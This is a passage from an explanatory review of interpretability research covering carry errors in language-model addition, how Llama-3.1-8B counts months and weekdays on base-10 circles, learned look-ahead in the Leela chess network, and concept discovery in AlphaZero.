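A model that produces the whole sum as one token can avoid carrying, as Claude does with 36 + 59. With longer numbers, the model writes the answer over several tokens, starting with the highest digits, so it has to determine whether the lower columns will produce a carry before it writes them. Most of the errors that Wen and colleagues saw in Qwen3-4B arose at this step.

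*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found similar mistakes in much larger models. The researchers asked models including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits, using 100 problems for each length. All became less accurate as the numbers grew longer, except a version of Gemini that could run code, which usually used a short program to do the sum.

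Many errors were what Bie and colleagues call close carries. In 10 + 19, the last column adds up to 9, one too few for a carry. A model that carries anyway writes 3 instead of 2 as the first digit. The opposite mistake is to miss a carry when a column adds up to exactly 10. For someone who follows the school method, 9 and 10 are no harder to tell apart than 4 and 15. The errors therefore suggest that the models estimate carries instead of calculating them exactly.

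Errors at different close carries seem largely independent. If a model gets each one wrong with probability p, it gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1 per cent and n = 20, that is about 82 per cent.

Other errors look more like a procedure applied to the wrong columns. If a model shifts one number by a place, 555,555 + 123,456 becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456, which is 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum, which a random answer would hardly ever do. A model that wrote such an answer must have lined up the digits wrongly and then added them largely correctly. Together, misalignment and close carries accounted for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's.

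How a model splits numbers into tokens seems to cause some of the misalignment. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. When Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned numbers, it most often shifted one by three places. But these results come only from the models' answers, and some models can work through intermediate steps before answering. So the errors may reflect a procedure spread over many passes through the network, with approximate rules inside each pass.

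Other behavioural evidence suggests that language models do not use a general procedure for addition. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites findings that models good at ordinary addition did badly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits, and sometimes gave different answers for a + b and b + a.

A network can still learn to carry when the digits are separated by spaces. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on multi-digit multiplication, where carries can be much larger than 1. The model got 89 per cent of the products exactly right with spaces between the digits, compared with 1 per cent without them. In the models that learned the task, the carry into each column corresponded to an angle on a ring, and activation patching showed that the middle layers use it. Nearly all the remaining errors were off by one. These models do represent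 the carry that column addition requires, but in the kind of circular form that researchers first found in networks trained on modular addition.

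## Do language models count months and weekdays around a circle?

Months and weekdays repeat, so counting them is a form of modular addition. August is month 8, so six months later is month 14. Subtracting 12 gives month 2, February. A model using the Clock algorithm could work this out by placing the twelve months around a circle and moving half a turn from August to February.

Researchers already knew that small transformers add numbers by representing them on circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for groups of similar features in language models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, some of these groups placed the weekdays or the months around a circle in calendar order.

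The researchers then gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly completed 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts, and Llama 3 8B completed 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 weekday prompts and 10 month prompts right, so having the circles is not enough for a model to count around them.

To test whether the two larger models use the circle, Engels and colleagues edited the activation at the starting day. They moved its position on the circle to that of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. They concluded that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks". The experiment shows that the models can read the starting day from the circle, but a model that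 then converted the day to a number and used ordinary addition would respond to the edit in the same way.

### Errors after December

Feucht and colleagues studied what happens after that first step in Llama-3.1-8B by asking it questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They asked similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock. The table gives the model's accuracy on questions that add at most one full cycle (12 months, 7 days or 24 hours), then on questions that add up to two. The last two columns split the larger set by whether the count passes the end of the cycle.

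| Task | Up to one cycle | Up to two cycles | Count stays within the cycle | Count passes the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 65% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 71% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 71% | 100% | 61% |

If Llama counted months around a circle, finding the month four months after November should be no harder than finding the month four months after January, because both are a third of a turn. Its errors suggest that it instead treats January as the start of a sequence.

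This is only a hint, because accuracy depends heavily on the wording. Llama 3 8B missed one of the 144 month prompts from Engels and colleagues, 78 of which run past December. When Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, its accuracy fell to 19 per cent.

### Finding the sum

To find where Llama combines the starting month with the number of months to add, the researchers used distributed alignment search at the last token of the question. Just before the MLP in layer 18, replacing the starting month produced the predicted answer in 93.4 per cent of tests, and replacing the number of months did so in 97.5 per cent. Just after the MLP, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower. Replacing the answer itself worked there in 85.2 per cent of tests for months, 98.3 per cent for weekdays and 94.3 per cent for hours.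 The answer also became available at this layer in plain additions such as "6 + 8 =".

If Llama reached the answer by moving around the calendar circle, the answer should lie on such a circle at layer 18. Probes found a circle for the starting month at its own token throughout the network, but they found no reliable circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. The probes covered only the top five principal components, so they could have missed a circle at layer 18 that accounted for less of the variance.

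### Exchanging sums and months

Patching between different kinds of question provided stronger evidence. If layer 18 holds an ordinary sum, the 14 from "6 + 8 =" should also work in a month question. Feucht and colleagues copied it into unrelated month questions and expected Llama to answer February. The patches succeeded about as often as Llama correctly answers month questions with sums of that size. The success rate was at least 40 per cent across months, weekdays and hours.

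The researchers also patched in the opposite direction, copying activations from month questions into plain additions. If Llama adds 8 and 6 to answer "six months after August", copying the activation from that question should make it answer 14. These patches produced the predicted number in more than 60 per cent of cases and never produced a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but their patches produced different numbers. This is the clearest evidence against a circle of twelve, on which 3 and 15 would be the same point.

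When the expected answer was 14, the patches also raised the probability of 114, sometimes above that of 14. The 60 per cent success rate counts these cases as correct. The researchers suggest that Llama doesn't represent the hundreds place in month questions because the sums never get that large. The periods of its number features support this explanation. They are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

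### Circles with the wrong periods

Zhou and colleagues had already found some of these periods in plain addition. To see whether Llama also uses them for the calendar, Feucht and colleagues trained probes only on plain sums and applied them to the other tasks. The same circles appeared. For six months after August, the positions are:

| Period | August (8) | Six months | Sum | Sums up to 36 at the same position |
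|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All even numbers |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24, 29, 34 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4, 14, 24, 34 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 14, 34 |
| 50 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 14 |

A circle with period 12 would put the sum directly at 2, the position of February. With these periods, Llama gets 14 and converts it to February in later layers. The original guess was partly right, because Llama adds on circles, but their periods suit decimal numbers rather than the calendar.

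The researchers tested this by changing the positions on the circles. "Four months after March" has the sum 7, so changing the position on every circle to the one for 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average across questions, these edits shifted probability to the intended answer in every task. Since the probes were not trained on months, weekdays or hours, this is good evidence that the tasks share the same features.

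But the edits worked only when the researchers made the circles about ten times their natural size, and success varied by question. Edits to "seven months after January" succeeded for most targets, while those to "three months after January" largely failed. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the interpretability company behind the study, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" because the edits needed exaggerated values.

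### Twenty-eight shared neurons

Feucht and colleagues also looked for the neurons that do the addition. In the MLP of layer 18, they selected neurons whose output pointed strongly along the directions that hold the answer to a plain sum. Only 28 neurons, or 0.2 per cent of those in the MLP, met the threshold. Sixteen neurons met the same criterion for months and 15 did for weekdays, all of them among the 28.

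The next table shows what happened when the researchers switched off either these neurons or all the others in that MLP. It covers questions that add at most one cycle, and the scores with no neurons switched off differ slightly from the earlier ones.

| Task | Intact | 28 neurons off | All others off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |
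| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |

The neurons fall into groups by period, and each group writes to the circle that has its period. Two neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and switching off just these two moved probability from the correct month to the neighbouring months.

These neurons can also multiply, as the Clock requires, because each neuron in Llama's MLPs outputs the product of two signals. In 17 of the 28, one signal depends mostly on the starting hour and the other on the number of hours to add. In one neuron, the first signal is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. In plain addition, however, both signals in every neuron respond to both numbers.

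Goodfire suggests that Llama reuses the addition neurons instead of learning a separate method for counting months because a network must learn many tasks with a limited number of weights. The experiments do not test this idea.

### Right sums, wrong months

Patching also helped to explain Llama's mistakes. Twenty months after October is June, because 10 + 20 = 30 and 30 − 24 = 6. Feucht and colleagues copied activations from questions like this that Llama had answered wrongly into plain addition problems. In 63 per cent of these interventions, the model gave the correct sum for the month question. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month.

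Some of the remaining 37 per cent may be failures of the patching method rather than errors in addition, because patches from month questions in general had a similar success rate.

Conversion also seems to get harder as the sum grows. Llama answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 68 per cent in the second cycle and 31 per cent in the third. Accuracy fell in much the same way when the researchers copied in sums from plain additions, which Llama rarely gets wrong. The researchers did not study how the model does the conversion.

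*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, extended the month questions to sums as high as 96. Training Llama on the correct answers for sums up to 24 raised its accuracy on the full set from 36.3 to 71.9 per cent. This practice with months strengthened decimal addition, since it made the base-10 circles clearer but hardly changed features with other periods.

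Todd and colleagues then trained Llama without showing it any correct answers. The training only pushed the starting month and the number of months towards their ideal positions on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. Accuracy rose to 73.3 per cent. But when they copied the improved positions into the original model, its accuracy was only 37.3 per cent, so training must have changed something besides the circles. If conversion was the weak step, cleaner inputs to the sum should make little difference on their own, but they did not identify what else improved.

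### Weekdays and other models

The weekday results are harder to interpret because weekdays have no standard numbering. Feucht and colleagues got consistent results from patching only when they numbered Monday as 5, whereas changing the circles worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They chose these numberings after seeing the results and say they do not understand how Llama numbers the days. The neuron tests don't depend on a numbering, so they are better evidence that Llama uses addition for weekdays too.

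All these experiments used Llama-3.1-8B. Engels and colleagues worked with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, so those models may use a different method. The questions also involved only counting forwards, so Llama-3.1-8B might handle "four months before July", or the number of months between two dates, differently.

### What the circle may be for

The circle of answers in Llama's later layers does affect the model's output. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve through the seven weekday answers at layer 28 in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, which shares several authors with Feucht and colleagues' paper. When they moved an activation along this curve from Tuesday to Friday, probability passed through Wednesday and Thursday in order. Moving it in a straight line made probability jump between days that are not neighbours.

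Without any edits, Llama's answers have a similar structure, with most of the probability on one day and much of the rest on the days on either side. The circle may therefore help the model choose between similar answers after it has done the addition. It may also have formed for reasons unrelated to counting. Wurgaft and colleagues cite evidence that statistics of the training text reflect which days are close together and shape the model's representations.

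In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) question whether the points between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly closer to Tuesday on Mistral's circle, as if the circle tracked time continuously. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts. Moving Wednesday's position halfway to Tuesday or Thursday changed Llama's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours.

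Gupta and colleagues also moved the day around the circle at layer 2. The output hardly changed near each weekday but changed rapidly between one day and the next. Only edits close to the output produced the smooth changes that Wurgaft and colleagues had reported. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle is better understood as seven separate states arranged in a ring. Separate states would be enough for Llama's method of addition, which only has to convert each starting day into a number.

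## Do chess networks look ahead without a search program?

Chess engines based on neural networks usually look ahead with a separate search program. DeepMind's AlphaZero works this way, as does Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same design. The network takes in a position and outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which predicts the result of the game. A tree search explores sequences of moves and runs the network on the resulting positions.

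Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how Leela's search chooses the sequences. It starts from the current position many times over. In each position s along the way, it follows the move a with the highest score

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

P(s, a) is the probability the policy assigns to the move, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N(s) is the total for all moves in that position. Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, and c sets the weight of the second term. The policy therefore has most influence on moves the search has rarely tried, and a move that leads to poor positions soon scores lower than other moves. When the search ends, the engine plays the move tried most often.

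Training adjusts the policy to match how often the search tried each move in self-play games. The network learns to predict the outcome of the search without running it. It might do this by recognising patterns, such as a knight that can attack two pieces at once, or by working out some of the later moves itself.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tried to decide between these possibilities in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They call both plausible and do not attribute the pattern-recognition view to any particular researcher. The closest support they cite for that view is from Veit and colleagues (2016), whose work suggests that networks with a residual stream tend to add up the results of many shallow circuits. By the strict standard, look-ahead in Leela is therefore a weaker example of an unanticipated algorithm than the board in Othello-GPT.

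### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's policy network without the search, so it chose each move in a single pass. A program that plays this way has reached ratings above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess, well above most amateurs but below the best human players.

The network is a transformer with 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads. It treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, and every square can draw on information from every other. A move's logit depends only on the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. The researchers therefore guessed that earlier layers store information about future moves on the squares involved in those moves.

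The researchers did not expect Leela to look ahead in every position, so they searched for positions that would be hard to solve without looking ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line of play. They discarded a puzzle if a much smaller Leela network gave more than 10 per cent probability to any of the winning side's moves, or if the full network gave any of these moves less than 50 per cent. To keep the line predictable, they also required the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

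This filter removes positions that simple heuristics can solve, but the rest may not require look-ahead. The small network has 390,000 parameters and the full one has 109 million, so the full network could have learned many more heuristics.

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. Anyone who considers only the first move sees White lose a knight for nothing. Jenner and colleagues count both players' moves, so the knight's move is the first, the pawn's capture the second and the rook's move the third.

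### Evidence from the square of a future move

The first experiment used activation patching. For each puzzle, the researchers tried small changes to the board, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, and chose one that made the winning move a bad one in the full network's policy but hardly affected the small network. They then patched activations from the altered board into the full network's run on the original board, one square and layer at a time.

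In the example, the altered board differed at h6. The square that mattered most changed from layer to layer:

| Layers | Most important square | Role in the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Early | h6 | Where the altered board differs |
| Middle | h4 | Where the rook will give checkmate |
| Late | g6 | Where the knight lands |

The squares h6 and g6 unsurprisingly matter, because the inputs differ only at h6 and the network reads the knight's move from g6 at the end. The evidence for look-ahead is that h4 also matters, even though nothing happens there until the third move.

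The same sequence appeared across the whole set of puzzles. The researchers measured effects in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares with none of the three roles in the table averaged 0.55.

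### Heads that connect the moves

If the network uses the third move to choose the first, it must carry information between the squares where those moves land. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn, and patching head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest effect. This head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example).

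Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. That would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, though, removing the single weight did not lower the log odds by as much as 1.5, so other components must often do the same job or make it unnecessary.

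Other heads seem to compute the consequences of future moves. Each head's attention follows the way one type of piece moves, and the researchers identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move brings a rook to h4, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack from there.

To test this, the researchers chose puzzles whose best line continues after the third move. They blocked the information leaving the third move's landing square, only in heads for the piece that would be standing there. They kept the connection to the square the piece comes from, so the network could still use the move itself. In 60 per cent of puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect. This is the best evidence that Leela uses the consequences of a future move as well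 as the move itself.

### Reading the third move

For the third line of evidence, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict where the third move lands. It gives each square y the score

(U h_y) · (V h_1) + k,

where h_y is the network's vector at that square, h_1 is the vector at the first move's landing square, U and V are trained matrices, and k is a trained constant. An attention head compares squares in almost the same way. The probe's prediction is the square with the highest score.

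After layer 12, the probe predicted the third move correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights, so the probe isn't solving the puzzles by itself. The choice of puzzles also raises the score, because the network solves all of them and the opponent's reply is usually obvious. The third move would be much harder to predict in an ordinary position, where several continuations may be reasonable.

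The patching experiments show that the network uses information stored on the third move's landing square, and the attention experiments show one route by which that information reaches the first move. Together with the probe, these experiments are strong evidence that the network looks ahead, in the sense that it uses information about moves that have not yet been played.

### What kind of look-ahead?

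Jenner and colleagues say they have no precise description of how Leela looks ahead. They followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. The results also do not show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions.

A tree search would play the knight's move and the pawn's capture on an internal board, then examine the result. A network could instead recognise that h4 is a dangerous square for a rook and that a knight on g6 would force the pawn to move. Both methods would store important information on h4 and send it to g6.

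In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues traced more of the steps in BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. Without search, BT4 solves 97.0 per cent of puzzles with a checkmate in two of the player's own moves, and 70.7 per cent of those with a checkmate in five. The researchers trained sparse replacements for its MLPs and attention heads, much as Lindsey and colleagues did for the MLPs of Claude. Each replacement splits a layer's work into 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any square. The researchers then switched off one feature at a time to see which other features and moves it affected.

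One of their puzzles has the same knight sacrifice on g6 and the same rook move to h4. Some features on g6 represented the pawn on h7 that guards the square, while a group on h4 represented the rook's attack. Features in the last layers carried the information about the attack back to g6. This confirms Jenner and colleagues' main finding in a second network, but it does not settle how the network works out the attack, because neither study identifies a representation of the whole board after the pawn captures the knight.

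Researchers know more about planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Sandmann and colleagues cite Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who identified planning circuits in such networks and showed that these circuits affect the output. *Path channels and plan extension kernels*, by Taufeeque and colleagues, describes a recurrent network in which parts of the internal state hold paths and certain weights extend them. A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly, so it can lengthen a plan step by step, whereas Leela runs each of its 15 layers only once. Sokoban also has no opponent whose replies could spoil a plan.

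### Longer lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the same Leela network with lines of up to seven moves, again counting both players' moves. The effect of a future move depended heavily on where the pieces landed. Patching the third move's square had the largest effect when the first two moves landed on the same square, as when the opponent takes a sacrificed piece. The effect was smaller when all three squares were different, and smallest when the second and third moves landed on the same square.

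The fifth move followed the same rule. Its square mattered most when the third and fourth moves shared a square, and least when the fourth and fifth did. In some of these puzzles, head 12 in layer 12 also carried information from the fifth move's square to the first move's square. Cruz infers that Leela has learned a general mechanism that it applies to moves at different distances into the future. A few patterns did not fit the rule. In one, the head carried information from the third move's square when the rule predicted the fifth's.

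This result also qualifies the earlier averages. In 83 per cent of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, compared with 47 per cent before filtering. The effects they measured were generally much weaker in the other 17 per cent. Cruz found that head 12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more when it doesn't. The best-documented mechanism may therefore be specialised for sacrifices that lead to checkmate.

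The evidence for the seventh move is weak. Cruz had about 2,200 puzzles of this length and had to relax the filter to get that many. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and the probe for it did only slightly better than on a random network. The main claim, that Leela considers moves up to seven ahead, is better read as an estimate of the limit of its look-ahead.

It is unclear how Leela handles the opponent's moves, the second and fourth in the line. Probes can predict where these moves land, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect when no other move in the line used them. Leela may represent the replies and use them in a way that patching a single square does not reveal, or the probes may be picking up information the network does not use.

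Cruz also acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A mechanism that works for both the third and fifth moves is harder to explain as memorised positions, but it could still be a general rule about how captures and threats follow one another.

### Two lines at once

To find out whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz looked for positions where it gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent. Each first move also had to lead to a predictable reply and a predictable third move, and the puzzle's recorded best line could not include checkmate. Of about four million Lichess puzzles, only 609 met all the conditions.

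When Cruz patched the square of either the main or the alternative first move, the other move became more likely. Patching the landing square of the alternative line's third move often made the main move more likely too. So Leela seems to represent the future of a move even when it may not choose that move. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one clear solution, and each pattern that Cruz analysed separately included only 36 to 111 puzzles.

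The result doesn't show that Leela compares the two lines. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to 1, so lowering one move's score makes the others more likely. Two separate calculations combined only at the output would therefore produce the same result.

Lin and colleagues' measurements in BT4 support this simpler account. For each of a position's two most likely moves, they listed the 100 features with the most influence on its probability. On average, the two lists shared only 7.05 per cent of their combined features, though this was more than the 0.17 per cent expected by chance. When BT4 strongly preferred one move, the overlap fell to 1.63 per cent. In those positions, switching off a feature changed later features on the same move's list by an average of 67.1 per cent, but those on the other move's list by only 1.8 per cent. BT4 therefore appears to assess its candidate moves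 largely in parallel, whereas a tree search uses the results from one line to decide which line to explore next.

### Correct moves that the network discards

Leela can look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues found this with the logit lens, which applies a network's output step to the activations of an earlier layer to show which move the network would choose if the remaining layers added nothing. They had to adapt the method because Leela rescales its residual stream after every attention and MLP step.

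Moves read from earlier layers were much weaker than the network's final choices. In a tournament, moves from layers 5, 10 and 13 were rated 993, 1,082 and 1,670, while the full network was rated 2,268. Layers are numbered from 0, and layer 13 is the second to last. Yet in many puzzles that the full network failed, an earlier layer had ranked the correct move first. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved.

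Of the puzzles with forgotten moves, 87.3 per cent have a solution that involves a sacrifice, and nearly half end in checkmate. In 68.3 per cent, the network chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers ran the network on the positions after the correct move and after the move it chose, its value output favoured the correct move in 97.0 per cent of cases.

An earlier layer might have ranked the right move first by luck, or because it ranks aggressive moves highly and these often solve puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner and colleagues' three experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found similar patterns. The probe predicted the third move's landing square with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. In one forgotten checkmate, removing the single attention weight between the two landing squares cut the correct move's probability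 from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

These tests show that information about the right line is present and still supports the correct move. They are less conclusive about how the earlier layer found that move. The researchers selected forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still ranked the correct move first. Removing the same attention weight displaced the move from first place in only 29.9 per cent of these puzzles. In the rest, other look-ahead components or ordinary heuristics must have kept it there.

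In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still first after the last attention step, so the final MLP displaced it. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers have a general preference for safe play. To measure such preferences, they used terms from the chess engine Stockfish that score features of a position, such as the safety of a king or the threats against a player. For each layer, they calculated the expected change in a score c,

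Δc = Σ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)],

where the sum runs over all legal moves and π(m) is the probability that the layer's policy gives to move m. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting their own side.

The researchers then pushed the activations at layer 13 in a direction that makes the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, far more than with random directions. This supports the idea that caution contributes to the override. But the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in this set that no layer had solved before the change, where there was no earlier answer to recover. Part of the improvement may therefore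 come from making the network more aggressive on puzzles that reward aggression.

Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure in BT4, in a position where White's queen could give immediate checkmate. The network gave the checkmate a probability of 28.8 per cent and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8 per cent. When Lin and colleagues switched off a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6 per cent. They attribute the mistake to the network overvaluing its defence. The evidence comes from only one position, but it suggests the same cause by a different method.

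When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training process on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the correct move, so the policy would have learned to favour that move if such positions had come up in training. The researchers think that caution is useful in most games and carries over to rare positions where it is wrong. In actual play, the search can usually correct the error, but it needs more steps with the final layer's policy than with the previous layer's. On puzzles that the network already solves, the final layer makes the search more efficient.

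## Did AlphaZero learn chess ideas that people did not have?

AlphaZero, the DeepMind engine whose design Leela copies, learned chess entirely from games against itself. It plays better than any person, so it may have learned things about chess that people don't know.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) first examined whether AlphaZero had learned what people already know about chess. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion. They studied AlphaZero's network without its search and defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. One function returns 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others score king safety or how freely the pieces can move. The team took some functions from the chess engine Stockfish and wrote 116 themselves.

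For each concept, the researchers trained linear probes on between 50,000 and 100,000 positions from human games. They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of training to find where and when the concept becomes readable in the network. Many concepts became readable, including whether the player to move is in check, could capture the opponent's queen or is about to be checkmated. The probes did poorly on the raw input and on an untrained network, so training must have made this information easier to read.

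McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's evaluation of a position from a weighted sum of human concepts. The weights show which concepts are associated with a good evaluation at each stage.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material (the total value of the pieces) and space began to predict the evaluation |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility began to predict it |
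| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network adopted the standard opening moves |
| About 32,000 | Probes for many concepts became much more accurate |
| After 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces approached those that players commonly use |

Before seeing the other results, Kramnik compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. In his view, the version at 16,000 training steps misjudged material and the one at 32,000 understood it well, while later versions improved mainly in judging attacks on the king. His view agrees with the order in the table.

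McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show correlation, not causation. For example, the probes could read Stockfish's measure of imbalance between the two sides' pieces from early layers, but not from the last layer of the network's main body, and the measure hardly helped to predict the evaluation.

### Why a list of known concepts is not enough

A probe needs a label for every position, so somebody has to write a function that defines a concept before looking for it. If AlphaZero had an idea that no player had ever described, none of these functions would match it. In *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a reader who shared the paper on the Alignment Forum worried that the approach would be hard to extend to fields where nobody can write such functions reliably.

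The results also suggested that the list of concepts was incomplete. For most concepts, the probes stopped improving by about layer 10 of 20, so the later layers must be choosing moves or computing something the list leaves out. McGrath and colleagues also used a method that splits activations into recurring patterns without labels, but they could not explain most of the patterns it found in later layers. They ended by asking whether researchers could learn something from the network that humans did not already know.

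In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) wanted a systematic way to find chess ideas that AlphaZero had learned but people did not have, and to teach them to people. Their example of machine knowledge comes from Go. It is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, a move that surprised both Lee and the commentators.

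### Finding a concept without naming it

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction v in the activations of one layer. They assume that concepts are linear, citing evidence that includes Nanda's work on Othello-GPT. To find v without labels, they use AlphaZero's search, which produces a preferred line of play and many worse ones from a given position. If a concept motivates the preferred line, it should be more present in the positions along that line than in those along a worse line.

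Write z_t⁺ for the activations after t moves of the better line and z_t⁻ for those after t moves of the worse one. The method looks for the v that minimises

‖v‖₁ (the sum of the absolute values of its entries)

subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ at every step t of the line.

The conditions require the better line to score at least as high along v as the worse line at every step. Minimising the sum pushes most entries of v to zero, which keeps the concept simple. An all-zero v would satisfy the conditions as written, so a usable version must require a minimum gap between the two scores.

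Suppose a layer has only two neurons and the required gap is 1. After one move, the first neuron is 2 higher in the better line and the second is 3 higher. After two moves, the first is again 2 higher, but the second is 1 lower. The smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0), which gives the second neuron zero weight because its difference changes sign. Finding the smallest v is a convex optimisation problem, so a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only better than those near it.

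For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality. They also add worse lines that branch off from the preferred line a move or two later, which narrows the possible directions. If two lines score about equally in the search, they discard the pair, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

The researchers wanted to favour ideas that AlphaZero learned late, so they took positions from its games where two versions of the network disagreed on the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, so it should score about 61 per cent against the weaker one.

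Schut and colleagues chose layers by comparing 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with grandmaster games and counting the independent directions that the activations covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and human games covered 7,857. In the policy layer, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. For the raw positions, they were nearly equal, at 728 and 730. The researchers take the larger counts in the two layers as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack, though an extra direction need not correspond to an idea a player could use.

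### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

The search for directions produces many that are useless or already familiar. To remove the useless ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether another network could learn from them. For each direction, they collected positions, which they call prototypes, where AlphaZero's preferred line satisfies the same inequalities. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained it to match the final version's policy on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others.

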